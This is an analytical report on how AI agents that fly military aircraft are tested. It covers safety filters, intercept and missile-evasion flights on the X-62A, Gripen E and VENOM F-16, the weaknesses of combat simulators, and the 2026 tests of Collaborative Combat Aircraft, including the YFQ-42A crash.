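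The aircraft has to be able to meet all the limits at once. At 600 feet per second, a level turn has a radius of about 2,900 feet at 4 g and about 6,500 feet at 2 g. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence 5,000 feet away can therefore stay inside it with a level turn at 4 g, but not if the load limit is 2 g. Designers must either make the filter act earlier or decide which limit the aircraft may break. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground.

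### The cost in combat

A filter that acts only at the last moment probably restricts manoeuvring little. AFRL reports that Auto ICAS still allows the hard, close-in manoeuvring of dogfight training, and the 1.5-second criterion keeps Auto GCAS from interrupting a pilot who is about to recover. Auto GCAS also has a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, which allows more freedom but gives less protection.

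Gradual filters can restrict an aircraft more than safety requires. Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and during the 25-second attempt to roll through the geofence, the pilot had almost no control over the turn. Its developers could make it less cautious by adjusting the mix or the backup manoeuvre. In the worked example, an aircraft 200 feet above the floor can stop a descent of 160 feet per second before reaching it, but the simple rule with α at 0.1 allows a descent of only 20 feet per second. An opponent without that restriction could dive past and gain an advantage.

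A filter can also make an agent predictable. An enemy who knew that the aircraft would begin a level turn near a certain boundary could force it there and be waiting behind it when it turned. Training the agent with the filter on might teach it to avoid such positions, but Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to do this as an open research question. This training might also teach the agent to rely on the filter and fly closer to the ground than it should.

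None of this evidence measures how the filter affects how often the agent wins. The direct test would be to fly the same agent against the same opponents with the filter on and off, then train a new opponent against the filtered version.

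## Long-range combat tests on the X-62A, VENOM F-16s and Gripen E

Since 2025, agents have flown fighters in beyond-visual-range combat tests in Sweden and the United States. Two agents from different developers have flown a Gripen E, Sweden's newest fighter, and one of them faced another crewed Gripen. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A intercepted a crewed jet 27 times using a real infrared sensor, and by July DARPA and the US Air Force were flying an agent on an F-16 modified for the purpose. These flights are good evidence that an agent can steer a fighter using live sensor data, but much weaker evidence about combat, because no developer has published how often its agent won or how it performed under jamming.

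### Why long-range combat is harder to test

Beyond visual range, an opponent appears only as a track, an estimate of position and motion built from sensor readings. The track may come from the aircraft's own radar or over a datalink from another aircraft, and it is always slightly out of date. A fighter flying at 300 metres per second moves 300 metres for every second of delay. An enemy can also jam a radar with noise that hides its echoes, or use decoys to create false tracks.

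Results also take longer to appear in long-range combat. In one case that Sun and Tan simulated, a missile needed 36 seconds to reach a target 16 nautical miles away. Their policies make a decision every 0.4 seconds, so an agent would make 90 more decisions between firing and learning whether the shot had hit. This delay makes it hard to tell which decision mattered, and having several aircraft on each side makes it harder. In informal early tests, Dantas and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for their own position worked against each other and left their formation uncovered. Switching to a shared reward solved the problem in training, but testers who see only that a formation lost still have to work out which aircraft made the mistake.

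Testers don't fire live missiles at crewed aircraft, so they use a computer model to determine whether each shot would have hit. The gun attacks in the X-62A dogfights were also simulated, but a gun hit depends mainly on where the two aircraft are when the gun fires, which instruments can measure. Because a missile hit depends on what happens during the half-minute after launch, the missile model limits the accuracy of the score even when both aircraft are real.

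Each flight also produces fewer results because the aircraft have to separate by many miles before each run. The X-62A averaged 3.4 intercepts per flight in the April 2026 tests, compared with about 17 test points per flight in its earlier missile-evasion tests.

### HAVE HEAT: 27 intercepts with an infrared sensor

The US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin flew the April tests under the name HAVE HEAT and announced them on 4 August (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The X-62A carried the Legion Pod, a sensor already in service that detects aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a T-38 jet trainer and sent the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into what Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls a "tactical intercept position". The agent did this 27 times in eight flights.

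The X-62A and its opponent exchanged data throughout their 2023 dogfights, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. HAVE HEAT removed this artificial condition. An infrared sensor gives off no signal that could warn the target, and radio jamming does not affect it, but it measures direction much more easily than distance. A camera system can estimate distance from an aircraft's apparent size only if it knows the true size, and a 10% error in the assumed wingspan produces a 10% error in distance. Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied their simulated target's wingspan by that amount. At long range, a fighter may appear as little more than a point of heat, which makes this method impractical.

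A pilot flew the T-38, according to AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026), but neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force has disclosed whether that pilot tried to escape. This matters because a conventional autopilot can intercept a target that flies straight by aiming for the point where their paths will cross. A target that turns, descends into cloud or drops flares is a far better test of an agent.

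Ron Fehlen, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, said the agent could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The company's figure of 27 counts intercepts, not attempts. If the agent succeeded in all 27 of 27 independent attempts, the calculation used for the 21 dogfight flights would put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 10.5%. If it failed three times in 30 attempts, its measured failure rate would be 10%. Either record would be impressive for a first campaign, but neither would meet an air force's standards for calling a weapon reliable.

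The Air Force's own account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), does not give the number of intercepts. It presents the tests as preparation for later work, such as adding a PhantomStrike radar to the X-62A, and mentions a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, that tested safety rules for autonomous aircraft. A radar would measure distance directly, but an enemy could detect and jam its signal.

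### Evading missiles that exist only in software

In late 2025, the X-62A flew missile-evasion tests called Have Remy. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a simulated warning of a ground-launched missile. According to Aerospace America, the team built dozens of agents and chose at least five to fly. On each run, the crew picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, then handed over control. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or went outside its safety limits.

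Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but some did not. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalled that one agent banked right and pushed to turn left, whereas a pilot would bank left and pull. The push lifted the crew out of their seats, and the agent then dived.

The manoeuvre may be a good tactic that pilots avoid because it is unpleasant, or it may work only because of a flaw in the simulated missile. The flight could not settle which, because it used the same kind of software model for the missile. Participants said they wanted to know whether the agents flew the real aircraft as they had flown the simulated one, and concluded that the agents did. They said they were not trying to measure how many missiles the agents dodged, since some scenarios were impossible to survive. Lockheed Martin's earlier long-range flights used even less real hardware. In 2024 its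 agent flew an L-29 jet through eight test cases per flight against a virtual opponent, according to Lockheed Martin (2024).

### VENOM: ordinary F-16s as test aircraft

Only one X-62A exists, which limits how fast evidence builds up. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme is therefore converting six F-16s from the ordinary fleet. The first flew about two years after the modifications began, according to D'Urso (2026) in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*.

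The VENOM conversion adds a kit that connects an agent to the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can take back control with a switch. These F-16s presumably lack the X-62A's software for imitating a simulated aircraft, so tests on them should show the sim-to-real gap on a frontline jet more directly.

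DARPA will use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to develop agents for long-range combat between groups of aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an agent was controlling a VENOM F-16 in flight, but did not mention an opponent, missile shots or combat results. Patrick Highland, the incoming manager of AIR, described long-range combat with several aircraft as an opportunity the programme now had. The flights announced so far are best understood as checks that the aircraft and the kit work.

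### Centaur and Saab's own agents on the Gripen E

Sweden's flights came closest to a long-range fight. Centaur, an agent that the German company Helsing trained by self-play, flew on a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third flight it faced a Gripen D with a human crew, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Centaur flew the aircraft and cued its pilot to fire simulated missiles, and a safety pilot could take over at any time, according to Helsing (2025).

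Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors ten months before HAVE HEAT, although a radar aircraft also supplied both sides with extra targeting data. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs it switched off the command data to test the agent's robustness. The companies did not publish how well Centaur did without outside data. That result would be valuable because it would show how much the agent depends on a link that an enemy is sure to attack.

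It is slightly unclear how much of the campaign was simulated. Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025) reports that Saab counts three flights, but Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that Saab and Helsing conducted the first two "via a simulator". Perhaps the Gripen E flew all three times but met only simulated opponents on the first two. Either way, Centaur flew against a real opponent once.

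The companies also did not disclose who won. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, who flew with Centaur, said it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support, but that some pilots still had a chance. This suggests the contest was close, or at least Centaur did not win every engagement, but it is only one participant's impression.

On 3 November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that an agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios and that Saab's agents could later assist a pilot or fly uncrewed jets. The announcement does not give the number of flights, the type of opponent or the results.

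| Test | Real | Simulated | Did the target resist? | Supervision | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | X-62A, infrared sensor, crewed T-38 | No weapon shots reported | Not disclosed | Presumably a safety pilot, as on earlier X-62A flights | Attempts, distances, sensor data |
| Have Remy, late 2025 | X-62A | Missile and its warning | The missile model chased the aircraft | Two-person crew | Share of missiles evaded |
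| VENOM, 2026 | F-16 | Not disclosed | No opponent reported | Pilot with a switch | Number of flights, results |
| Centaur, 2025 | Gripen E, its sensors, crewed Gripen D on one flight | Weapons, possibly the first two opponents | The Gripen D played an opponent, but its freedom to manoeuvre is unclear | Safety pilot | Wins, losses, effect of lost data |
| Saab's agents, 2026 | Gripen E | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Opponent, number of flights, results |

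### Sensors, missiles and opponents in a training simulator

The developers of the agents in these flights have published little about their simulators. Academic papers from 2025 and 2026 describe the usual components of such simulators in more detail, and each component involves a simplification that an agent might learn to depend on.

In Sun and Tan's simulator, each aircraft keeps a list of the enemies it has detected, and its radar's range and performance depend on the aircraft type. When the agent decides to fire, the simulator picks the target and the missile, so the agent never learns to choose between two doubtful tracks. Dantas and colleagues' version includes radar, a receiver that warns of enemy radar, a datalink and support from ground radar.

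*Missiles.* Sun and Tan calculate the drag on a missile as

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,V^2\,C\,S$$

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the missile's speed, S is a reference area and C is a coefficient that varies with speed. Once the motor burns out, drag steadily slows the missile, and a slow missile cannot turn hard enough to follow a fighter. Air density makes a large difference. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) starts its fights at 3 km, where standard air is about 65% denser than at the 25,000 feet that Dantas and colleagues use. At the same speed, a missile would meet about 65% more drag. In reality, pilots climb before firing to give their missile thinner air, and dive to drag an enemy's missile into thicker air. The aircraft in the simulation by Dantas and colleagues stay at one altitude, so their agents can learn neither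 tactic.

Sun and Tan provide scripted opponents with labels such as "aggressive" and "standoff". For dogfights, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* draws opponents from the agent's own trained policies, using an attacking policy 40% of the time, one that manoeuvres for position 40% of the time and a defensive one 20% of the time. These opponents are more varied, but they all come from the same training method. None of these sets includes an opponent trained to exploit the finished agent, which is the kind that defeated KataGo.

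The fights in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* take place in a box 200 km long and 100 km wide, with two aircraft on each side and four missiles per aircraft. An aircraft that touches the edge counts as destroyed. After 15 minutes, the side with more survivors wins. An agent can therefore win by forcing an opponent into a boundary that would not exist in real combat, or by shooting down one aircraft and then avoiding combat until time runs out. Avoiding combat after a kill would be sensible in some wars, but in others it would leave the surviving enemy free to bomb its target.

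Win rates from such simulators need careful interpretation. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) reports a peak win rate of 87% in two-against-two fights and describes the agents' coordination as robust. That figure is the highest point on a training curve, so it partly reflects the choice of a favorable moment in training. It also measures success during training rather than against unfamiliar opponents.

### How an eight-second missile error changes the best tactic

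Sun and Tan give an example of how much one modelling choice can matter. They fired a simulated AIM-120 missile at an F-16 flying straight, 16.21 nautical miles away, and changed only the missile's steering method. With a basic method, the missile hit after 36 seconds at Mach 1.35. With a more advanced method that makes the missile climb into thinner air first, it hit after 28 seconds at Mach 1.71, with about 60% more energy left to chase a turning target. This was a single case, and the original flight paths no longer exist, so Sun and Tan treat it as a rough check on the simulator, not as a measurement of the real weapon.

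Now suppose that an agent trains with the 28-second missile, but the real one takes 36 seconds. A missile of this type needs updates from the aircraft that fired it until its own radar can find the target. Assume that this happens ten seconds before impact. Assume also that the enemy has fired back, and that the agent has to turn away within 22 seconds of its own shot to survive. It can guide its missile and still escape only if

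$$T - 10 \le 22$$

where T is the missile's flight time in seconds. The tactic works for any flight time up to 32 seconds.

| | In the simulator | In the real fight |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight time | 28 s | 36 s |
| Missile needs guidance until | 18 s | 26 s |
| Agent must turn away by | 22 s | 22 s |
| Firing at 16 miles and guiding the missile | Agent hits and escapes | Agent cannot do both |

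In the simulator, the best tactic is to fire at 16 miles, guide the missile for 18 seconds and turn away. In the real fight, the missile needs 26 seconds of guidance. An agent that turns away after 18 seconds leaves it unguided for the last eight, and it will probably miss if the target turns. If the agent keeps guiding it for the full 26 seconds, the enemy's missile hits first. The agent would do better to fire from closer range, or to use the first shot only to force the enemy to turn.

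In the opposite case, an agent that trained with the 36-second missile would hold its fire at 16 miles and waste the advantage of a better weapon. The turning time and guidance time here are invented, but the eight-second difference comes from changing a single component of a published simulator. An error of a few seconds is enough to reverse the choice, and the agent would fly the wrong tactic as smoothly as the right one. A flight test would not reveal the error if it used the same missile model to score the shots.

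Developers can vary the missile's performance during training, as Lockheed Martin did with flight dynamics, so that the agent does not rely on one exact flight time. The agent would probably learn a more cautious tactic that works across the whole range. This helps only if the range includes the real missile's performance, and air forces know much less about an enemy's missiles than about their own.

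### Jamming and decoys

Electronic warfare is the largest omission in the published simulators. Sun and Tan list it as incomplete, along with communications, weather, terrain that blocks radar, and detailed countermeasures such as decoys. An agent trained without decoys gets no practice in telling false tracks from real ones, because every track in its training belonged to a real aircraft.

Suppose an agent with four missiles faces two enemy fighters. Without decoys, it can fire two missiles at each. If the enemy adds six decoys that look identical to the fighters on radar, the agent sees eight tracks. If it fires one missile at each of four tracks chosen at random, on average only one missile will go towards a real fighter. The agent then has no missiles left, and may not learn of its mistake until half a minute after the last shot. A human pilot might make the same mistake, but could also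 become suspicious when an enemy formation suddenly grew from two to eight.

Jammers and decoys also differ from ordinary noise because the enemy chooses the errors they produce, perhaps after studying how the agent reacts. An agent can learn to average out random errors, which tend to cancel over many readings.

Combining sensors is the most promising defence against jamming and decoys. A decoy that fools a radar may not give off the right heat, and radio jamming does not affect the infrared Legion Pod, although cloud and flares can interfere with it. The X-62A will be able to test such combinations once it has both its radar and the pod, but neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has announced a test with jamming or decoys.

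### Measured losses when conditions change

No public results from these flights compare an agent's performance with and without jamming, sensor noise or an unfamiliar opponent. The closest measurements come from simulation and cover other kinds of change.

Sun and Tan tested how their F-16-trained agent performs when the conventional controller beneath it has the wrong settings. They flew the same agent on five aircraft, first with a controller tuned to each one and then with the F-16's settings on all of them. Each figure below comes from 960 fights against one fixed scripted opponent.

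| Aircraft | Win rate with its own controller settings | Win rate with F-16 settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The agent won four in five fights on the F-22 but none when the aircraft had the wrong settings, although the agent's tactics had not changed. An agent trained on all five aircraft still won only 0.3% of fights on an F-22 with the wrong settings. Damage to a wing or a faulty software update could cause a similar mismatch, and testing the agent alone would not predict the result. The drop in win rate ranged from six percentage points on the F-4N to 80 on the F-22, so a test on one type of aircraft is a poor guide to results on another.

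Dantas and colleagues measured the effect of missing information in a different task. They used 30 recorded simulator flights to train networks to imitate a pilot's attack on a ground target. One version received basic instrument readings along with the aircraft's speeds, turning rates and accelerations, while another received only the instrument readings.

R² measures the share of the variation in the pilot's commands that each network reproduced, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the extra information, a simple network fell from 0.73 to 0.32. A network with a short memory fell less, from 0.97 to 0.67, presumably because it could work out some of the missing speeds from changes in recent readings. Memory therefore seems useful when sensors are incomplete. But these networks had trained without the missing inputs, so they could adapt. An agent that trained with a sensor and lost it mid-fight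 could do much worse.

### Claims of validation and DARPA's open questions

Helsing wrote in June 2025 that Centaur had "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions and that its training method created "mission-ready" systems that could handle real warfare. It cited the Gripen flights as proof. The announcement came only eight days after the third flight, however, and according to EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E*, the team still had to analyse the data. A successful flight shows that the software runs on the aircraft and that the agent can fly it, but not how the agent would handle an enemy who jams its radar and is trying to shoot it down.

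In 2026 Saab made a narrower claim, that its agents' ability in long-range combat had now been "validated under real flight conditions". Engineers normally use "validated" to mean that a system does what its users need. Saab has not published the opponent or the result, so outsiders can conclude only that the agent controlled the aircraft during the scenarios. Saab also points to millions of simulated flight hours. At the speed of Sun and Tan's simulator, about 400 copies running in parallel would produce a million hours in a day, so the total mostly measures computing power. If the missile model is wrong by eight seconds, the agents learn the same mistake throughout those hours.

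The companies can reasonably argue that their flights are important. Saab and Helsing went from defining the scenario to flying it in under six months, on a frontline fighter and outside a dedicated test range. HAVE HEAT used a sensor that squadrons already carry. These tests suggest that getting a trained network to work with real avionics is no longer the serious obstacle it was a few years ago. Military secrecy also explains some of the gaps, since a published win rate or detection range would help an enemy.

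DARPA was more cautious in July 2026, three months after the HAVE HEAT flights. James Valpiani, then its programme manager for AIR, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of modern war. His caution is more persuasive than an outside critic's would be, because he commanded the Test Pilot School when the X-62A flew its dogfights and predicted "tremendous potential" for AI in long-range combat in the same statement. It is also consistent with everything the developers have published, since none of their figures measures performance against a determined opponent.

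AIR plans to use the VENOM F-16s to answer some of these questions, with several agents flying together in increasingly complex scenarios. The most informative early result would be a comparison of how one unchanging agent performs against pilots who are free to evade, first with all its sensors and datalinks working and then with some of them jammed.

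## Testing uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft before they enter squadrons

The agents on the X-62A, the VENOM F-16 and the Gripen all flew with a pilot on board who could take over. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has no cockpit, so its software must handle any fault that a distant operator does not notice in time. The US Air Force ordered two CCA designs into production in June 2026, before either had fired a missile and about a year before it plans to choose the main supplier of the aircraft's mission software. Later tests showed that the aircraft can fire missiles, take orders from a fighter pilot and manoeuvre as a pair. The results announced so far mostly concern whether these functions work at all, and give little evidence of how well the software would fight.

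### Two aircraft with interchangeable software

General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, previously called Dark Merlin, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. The Y marks a prototype, and production aircraft omit it. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, describes two very different designs. Vengeance has stealthy features and can carry missiles in an internal bay, which keeps its radar signature small. Fury carries weapons only under its wings and derives from a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training.

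Each aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy that keeps it in the air, and other companies can supply the mission autonomy that chooses its tactics. By February 2026, Collins Aerospace was testing its mission software, Sidekick, on the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI was testing Hivemind on the YFQ-44A.

Both programs follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting mission software to an aircraft. Software written to the standard can run on any aircraft that supports it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* gives the standard's main purpose as avoiding "vendor lock", in which a buyer depends on one company for every later change.

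In February, Anduril tested switching between mission software during a single flight of a Fury, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness*. The flight autonomy took the aircraft to the test area and handed control to Hivemind, which carried out a series of set tasks. Anduril's own mission software then took control and repeated the same tasks.

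The flight showed that two suppliers' programs can control the same airframe, but not that tactics carry over from one airframe to another. Sun and Tan's F-16 policy won less often on average when it flew other types, even with suitable controllers. Vengeance and Fury differ in shape and in how they carry weapons, so a learned policy might need retraining for each. The Air Force has six approved software suppliers and two aircraft, or 12 combinations. Test results for one combination are only partial evidence about the others.

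Using several suppliers could also make the fleet harder to exploit. The adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat other Go programs. If Hivemind and Sidekick have different weaknesses, an enemy trained against one might do badly against the other, and might not know which it was facing. But the Air Force plans to select one primary supplier for these first aircraft, and would lose much of that protection unless it also buys licences from others.

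### How much of the mission software is learned

The Air Force's announcements about the architecture and the software contracts refer to "algorithms" and "mission autonomy" without distinguishing trained policies from hand-written rules. Shield AI trained the agents it flew on the X-62A, so Hivemind may well use learned tactics on CCAs too, but that history does not show which functions are learned. The flights do not show this either, because a scripted program can also hold a formation, fly an intercept, or do anything Sidekick does in a demonstration.

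The clearest evidence about learned agents on aircraft of this kind comes from two XQ-58 drones at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which are roughly the size of a CCA and which the Air Force uses as stand-ins. Major Trent McMullen, whose squadron tests them, told Aerospace America that the team began with basic navigation and safety checks, then flew one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range with agents that ranged from scripts to reinforcement learning. Most recently, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two autonomous XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario.

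That last test mainly studied how much work it takes for a pilot to manage autonomous aircraft while flying a fighter. The team recommended ways for the cockpit to display what the drones are doing and are set to do next. The findings are useful for CCAs, but the test did not measure how well a learned agent fights compared with a scripted one.

McMullen also said that fitting the agents to older hardware, datalinks and requirements written without autonomy in mind was harder than creating them. McMullen's experience suggests that connecting a trained network to real avionics still takes considerable work when several older aircraft and links have to operate together, although the Gripen and HAVE HEAT flights had suggested that it was becoming routine.

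Engineers can conclude less from a successful test when more of the aircraft's behaviour is learned. They can read a script and work out what it will do in a situation nobody has flown. With a learned policy they have to sample its behaviour, and the results show little about situations outside the sample. If the tactics in the 2026 CCA flights came mostly from scripts, those flights add little to the evidence about learned agents.

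### The crash on 6 April 2026

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company paused YFQ-42A flights that day, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), and reviewed the crash with the Air Force.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and the technical authorities accepted the change after an evaluation. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) dates the next flight to 20 May, 44 days after the crash.

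In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, president of the General Atomics division that builds the aircraft, attributed the fault to a new high-performance autopilot that the company had designed for the CCA prototype. General Atomics has logged more than nine million flight hours with its Predator family of drones, but an autopilot designed from scratch benefits from that experience only indirectly.

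The company's statements do not give the size or direction of the error. Basic flight mechanics shows why even a modest one can be dangerous. In level flight, lift has to equal weight:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,V^2\,S\,C_L$$

Here W is the weight, ρ is the air density, V is the speed, S is the wing area and $C_L$ is the lift coefficient, which rises as the nose points further above the direction of travel, until the wing stalls. If the aircraft is 10% heavier than the autopilot calculates, it needs about 5% more speed to fly at the same angle. Just after take-off it is slow and may have little speed to spare.

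The centre of gravity, the point where the aircraft would balance, affects how strongly it responds to its controls. For a stable aircraft, the change in nose angle that follows a small movement of the pitch control is roughly

$$\Delta\alpha \propto \frac{\Delta\delta}{d}$$

where Δα is the change in the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, Δδ is the movement of the control surface, and d is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the neutral point, where the extra lift acts when the nose rises. Suppose the autopilot assumes that d is 20 centimetres but it is really 10. Each correction then moves the nose twice as far as the autopilot expects. It may overcorrect, then overcorrect again in the other direction, with too little height to recover. If the centre of gravity lies behind the neutral point, the aircraft is unstable and needs constant, accurate corrections to fly at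 all.

The crash was a failure of flight autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the autopilot is separate from the mission software that Shield AI and Collins supply. Neither the crash nor the quick repair is therefore evidence about whether learned tactics are safe.

It does matter to learned agents indirectly, because they depend on the flight software that carries out their commands, as Sun and Tan's F-22 results with the wrong controller settings showed. An agent that commands a sensible turn can still lose the aircraft if the autopilot incorrectly predicts how the airframe will respond. Testers therefore have to check each mission program together with the flight software it will use, especially in hard manoeuvres that ordinary flights never include.

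A safety filter might not have helped either. A filter like Auto GCAS has to predict how the aircraft will respond. If it gets the aircraft's weight and balance from the same faulty calculation as the autopilot, both can be wrong at once. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the filter its own estimate of weight and balance.

The six-week recovery is also a poor guide to how long a learned fault would take to fix. Investigators traced this crash to one calculation, which engineers could correct. Dangerous behavior in a neural network may have no single line of code to correct, so developers would have to retrain the policy and then check for new faults caused by the retraining.

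The crash also raises the number of flights needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the YFQ-42A's crash rate is below 1%, from 299 to 473. The Air Force could reasonably argue that the software change removed the fault and start a new count, but it would then have to leave out all the flights made before the change.

### The 2026 tests in order

The Air Force started with aircraft carrying dummy weapons and progressed to sending four aircraft to a large exercise. Most of these steps tested the aircraft and their links to people and weapons.

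| When | Test | What it mainly exercised |
|---|---|---|
| From February | Prototypes carry inert missiles | Handling, structural strength and fit between aircraft and weapon |
| April | Ordinary airmen operate a YFQ-44A | Launching and maintaining the aircraft with a small team |
| Reported in July | YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 | The chain from an operator's order to a missile launch |
| Early October | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | Command from another cockpit |
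| 26 October | Two FQ-44As manoeuvre together | Coordination under Hivemind |
| November | YFQ-42A fires an AIM-120 | Launch from an internal bay |
| December | Two aircraft of each type join Emerald Flag | Working within a larger force |

The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* describes the first step, carrying weapons, as developmental testing like that of any other aircraft. The aircraft carried inert missiles and did not release them. Engineers then checked the datalink between aircraft and weapon, and tested in a simulated environment whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

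In the same week as the YFQ-42A crash, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group that works out how to use CCAs, flew the YFQ-44A several times from Edwards Air Force Base. Ordinary airmen operated it, rather than engineers or test pilots. Anduril's Tyler Gavin told Aerospace America that operators and maintainers had learned their jobs within a week, and that one maintainer could prepare the aircraft for its next flight. This is encouraging evidence that the aircraft is easy to use, and these flights came closer to operational testing than any of the other early tests.

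*The YFQ-44A missile shot.* Anduril's account in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) gives the sequence.

1. The aircraft took off from Edwards.
2. Lattice, Anduril's own software, received a track of the target.
3. A human operator ordered the aircraft to engage.
4. The aircraft fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile that US fighters carry.

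The target was simulated. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) adds that the missile was inert, so it presumably had a motor but no explosive warhead. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target" after launch. The test therefore covered the whole sequence from order to guided flight, not just whether the missile separated cleanly.

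The test did not evaluate an agent's judgement, because the target track came from an external source, a person decided to shoot, and the software Anduril credits was Lattice, not Hivemind. As in the earlier long-range tests, modelling is the only way to determine whether the missile would have hit a fighter that was trying to escape.

Firing live missiles at uncrewed targets would give stronger evidence than simulated shots, because the result would not depend on a missile model. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28, an uncrewed jet similar to a CCA, hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120. The US Air Force also has QF-16s, which are F-16s converted into full-size targets. A CCA could fire at a QF-16 while the target turned, dived and released decoys.

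General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its AIM-120 over the China Lake range in California in November, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). The Air Force announced the shot on 30 November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this target was digital too.

Firing a missile from a bay is harder than firing one from under a wing because the missile has to pass through disturbed air without hitting the aircraft. Firing also suddenly changes the aircraft's weight and balance, both of which the autopilot had miscalculated in April. A successful launch is some evidence that the corrected software can handle such a change, but one shot tests only one combination of speed, height and load.

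*Control from an F-22.* Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level instructions in flight in early October. Given an instruction such as "go there and search", the software chooses a route and avoids other aircraft, so the pilot does not have to steer the uncrewed aircraft. Such a demonstration shows that the aircraft can receive and follow these orders when the link works. In combat, it would also have to behave sensibly when an order arrives late, contradicts an earlier one or comes from an enemy imitating the pilot.

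On 26 October, Hivemind flew two of Anduril's FQ-44As together over a Nevada range. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) describes coordinated air combat manoeuvres. Stassis reports that the aircraft carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range, so this was not a close-in dogfight. The account in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) comes from Shield AI, which has an interest in the result.

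Flying two aircraft together adds the risk that they collide or fire at the same target. They can also leave their formation uncovered, as the agents built by Dantas and colleagues did in early tests. Completing a planned set of manoeuvres together rules out only the most basic coordination failures. A better test would be to measure how the pair reacts when an opponent forces the aircraft apart or when one loses its datalink.

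On 3 December, the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s landing at Tyndall in Florida, about 1,785 miles away. Neither type can refuel in the air, so the journey is evidence about their range. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls the exercise the largest evaluation of the aircraft so far.

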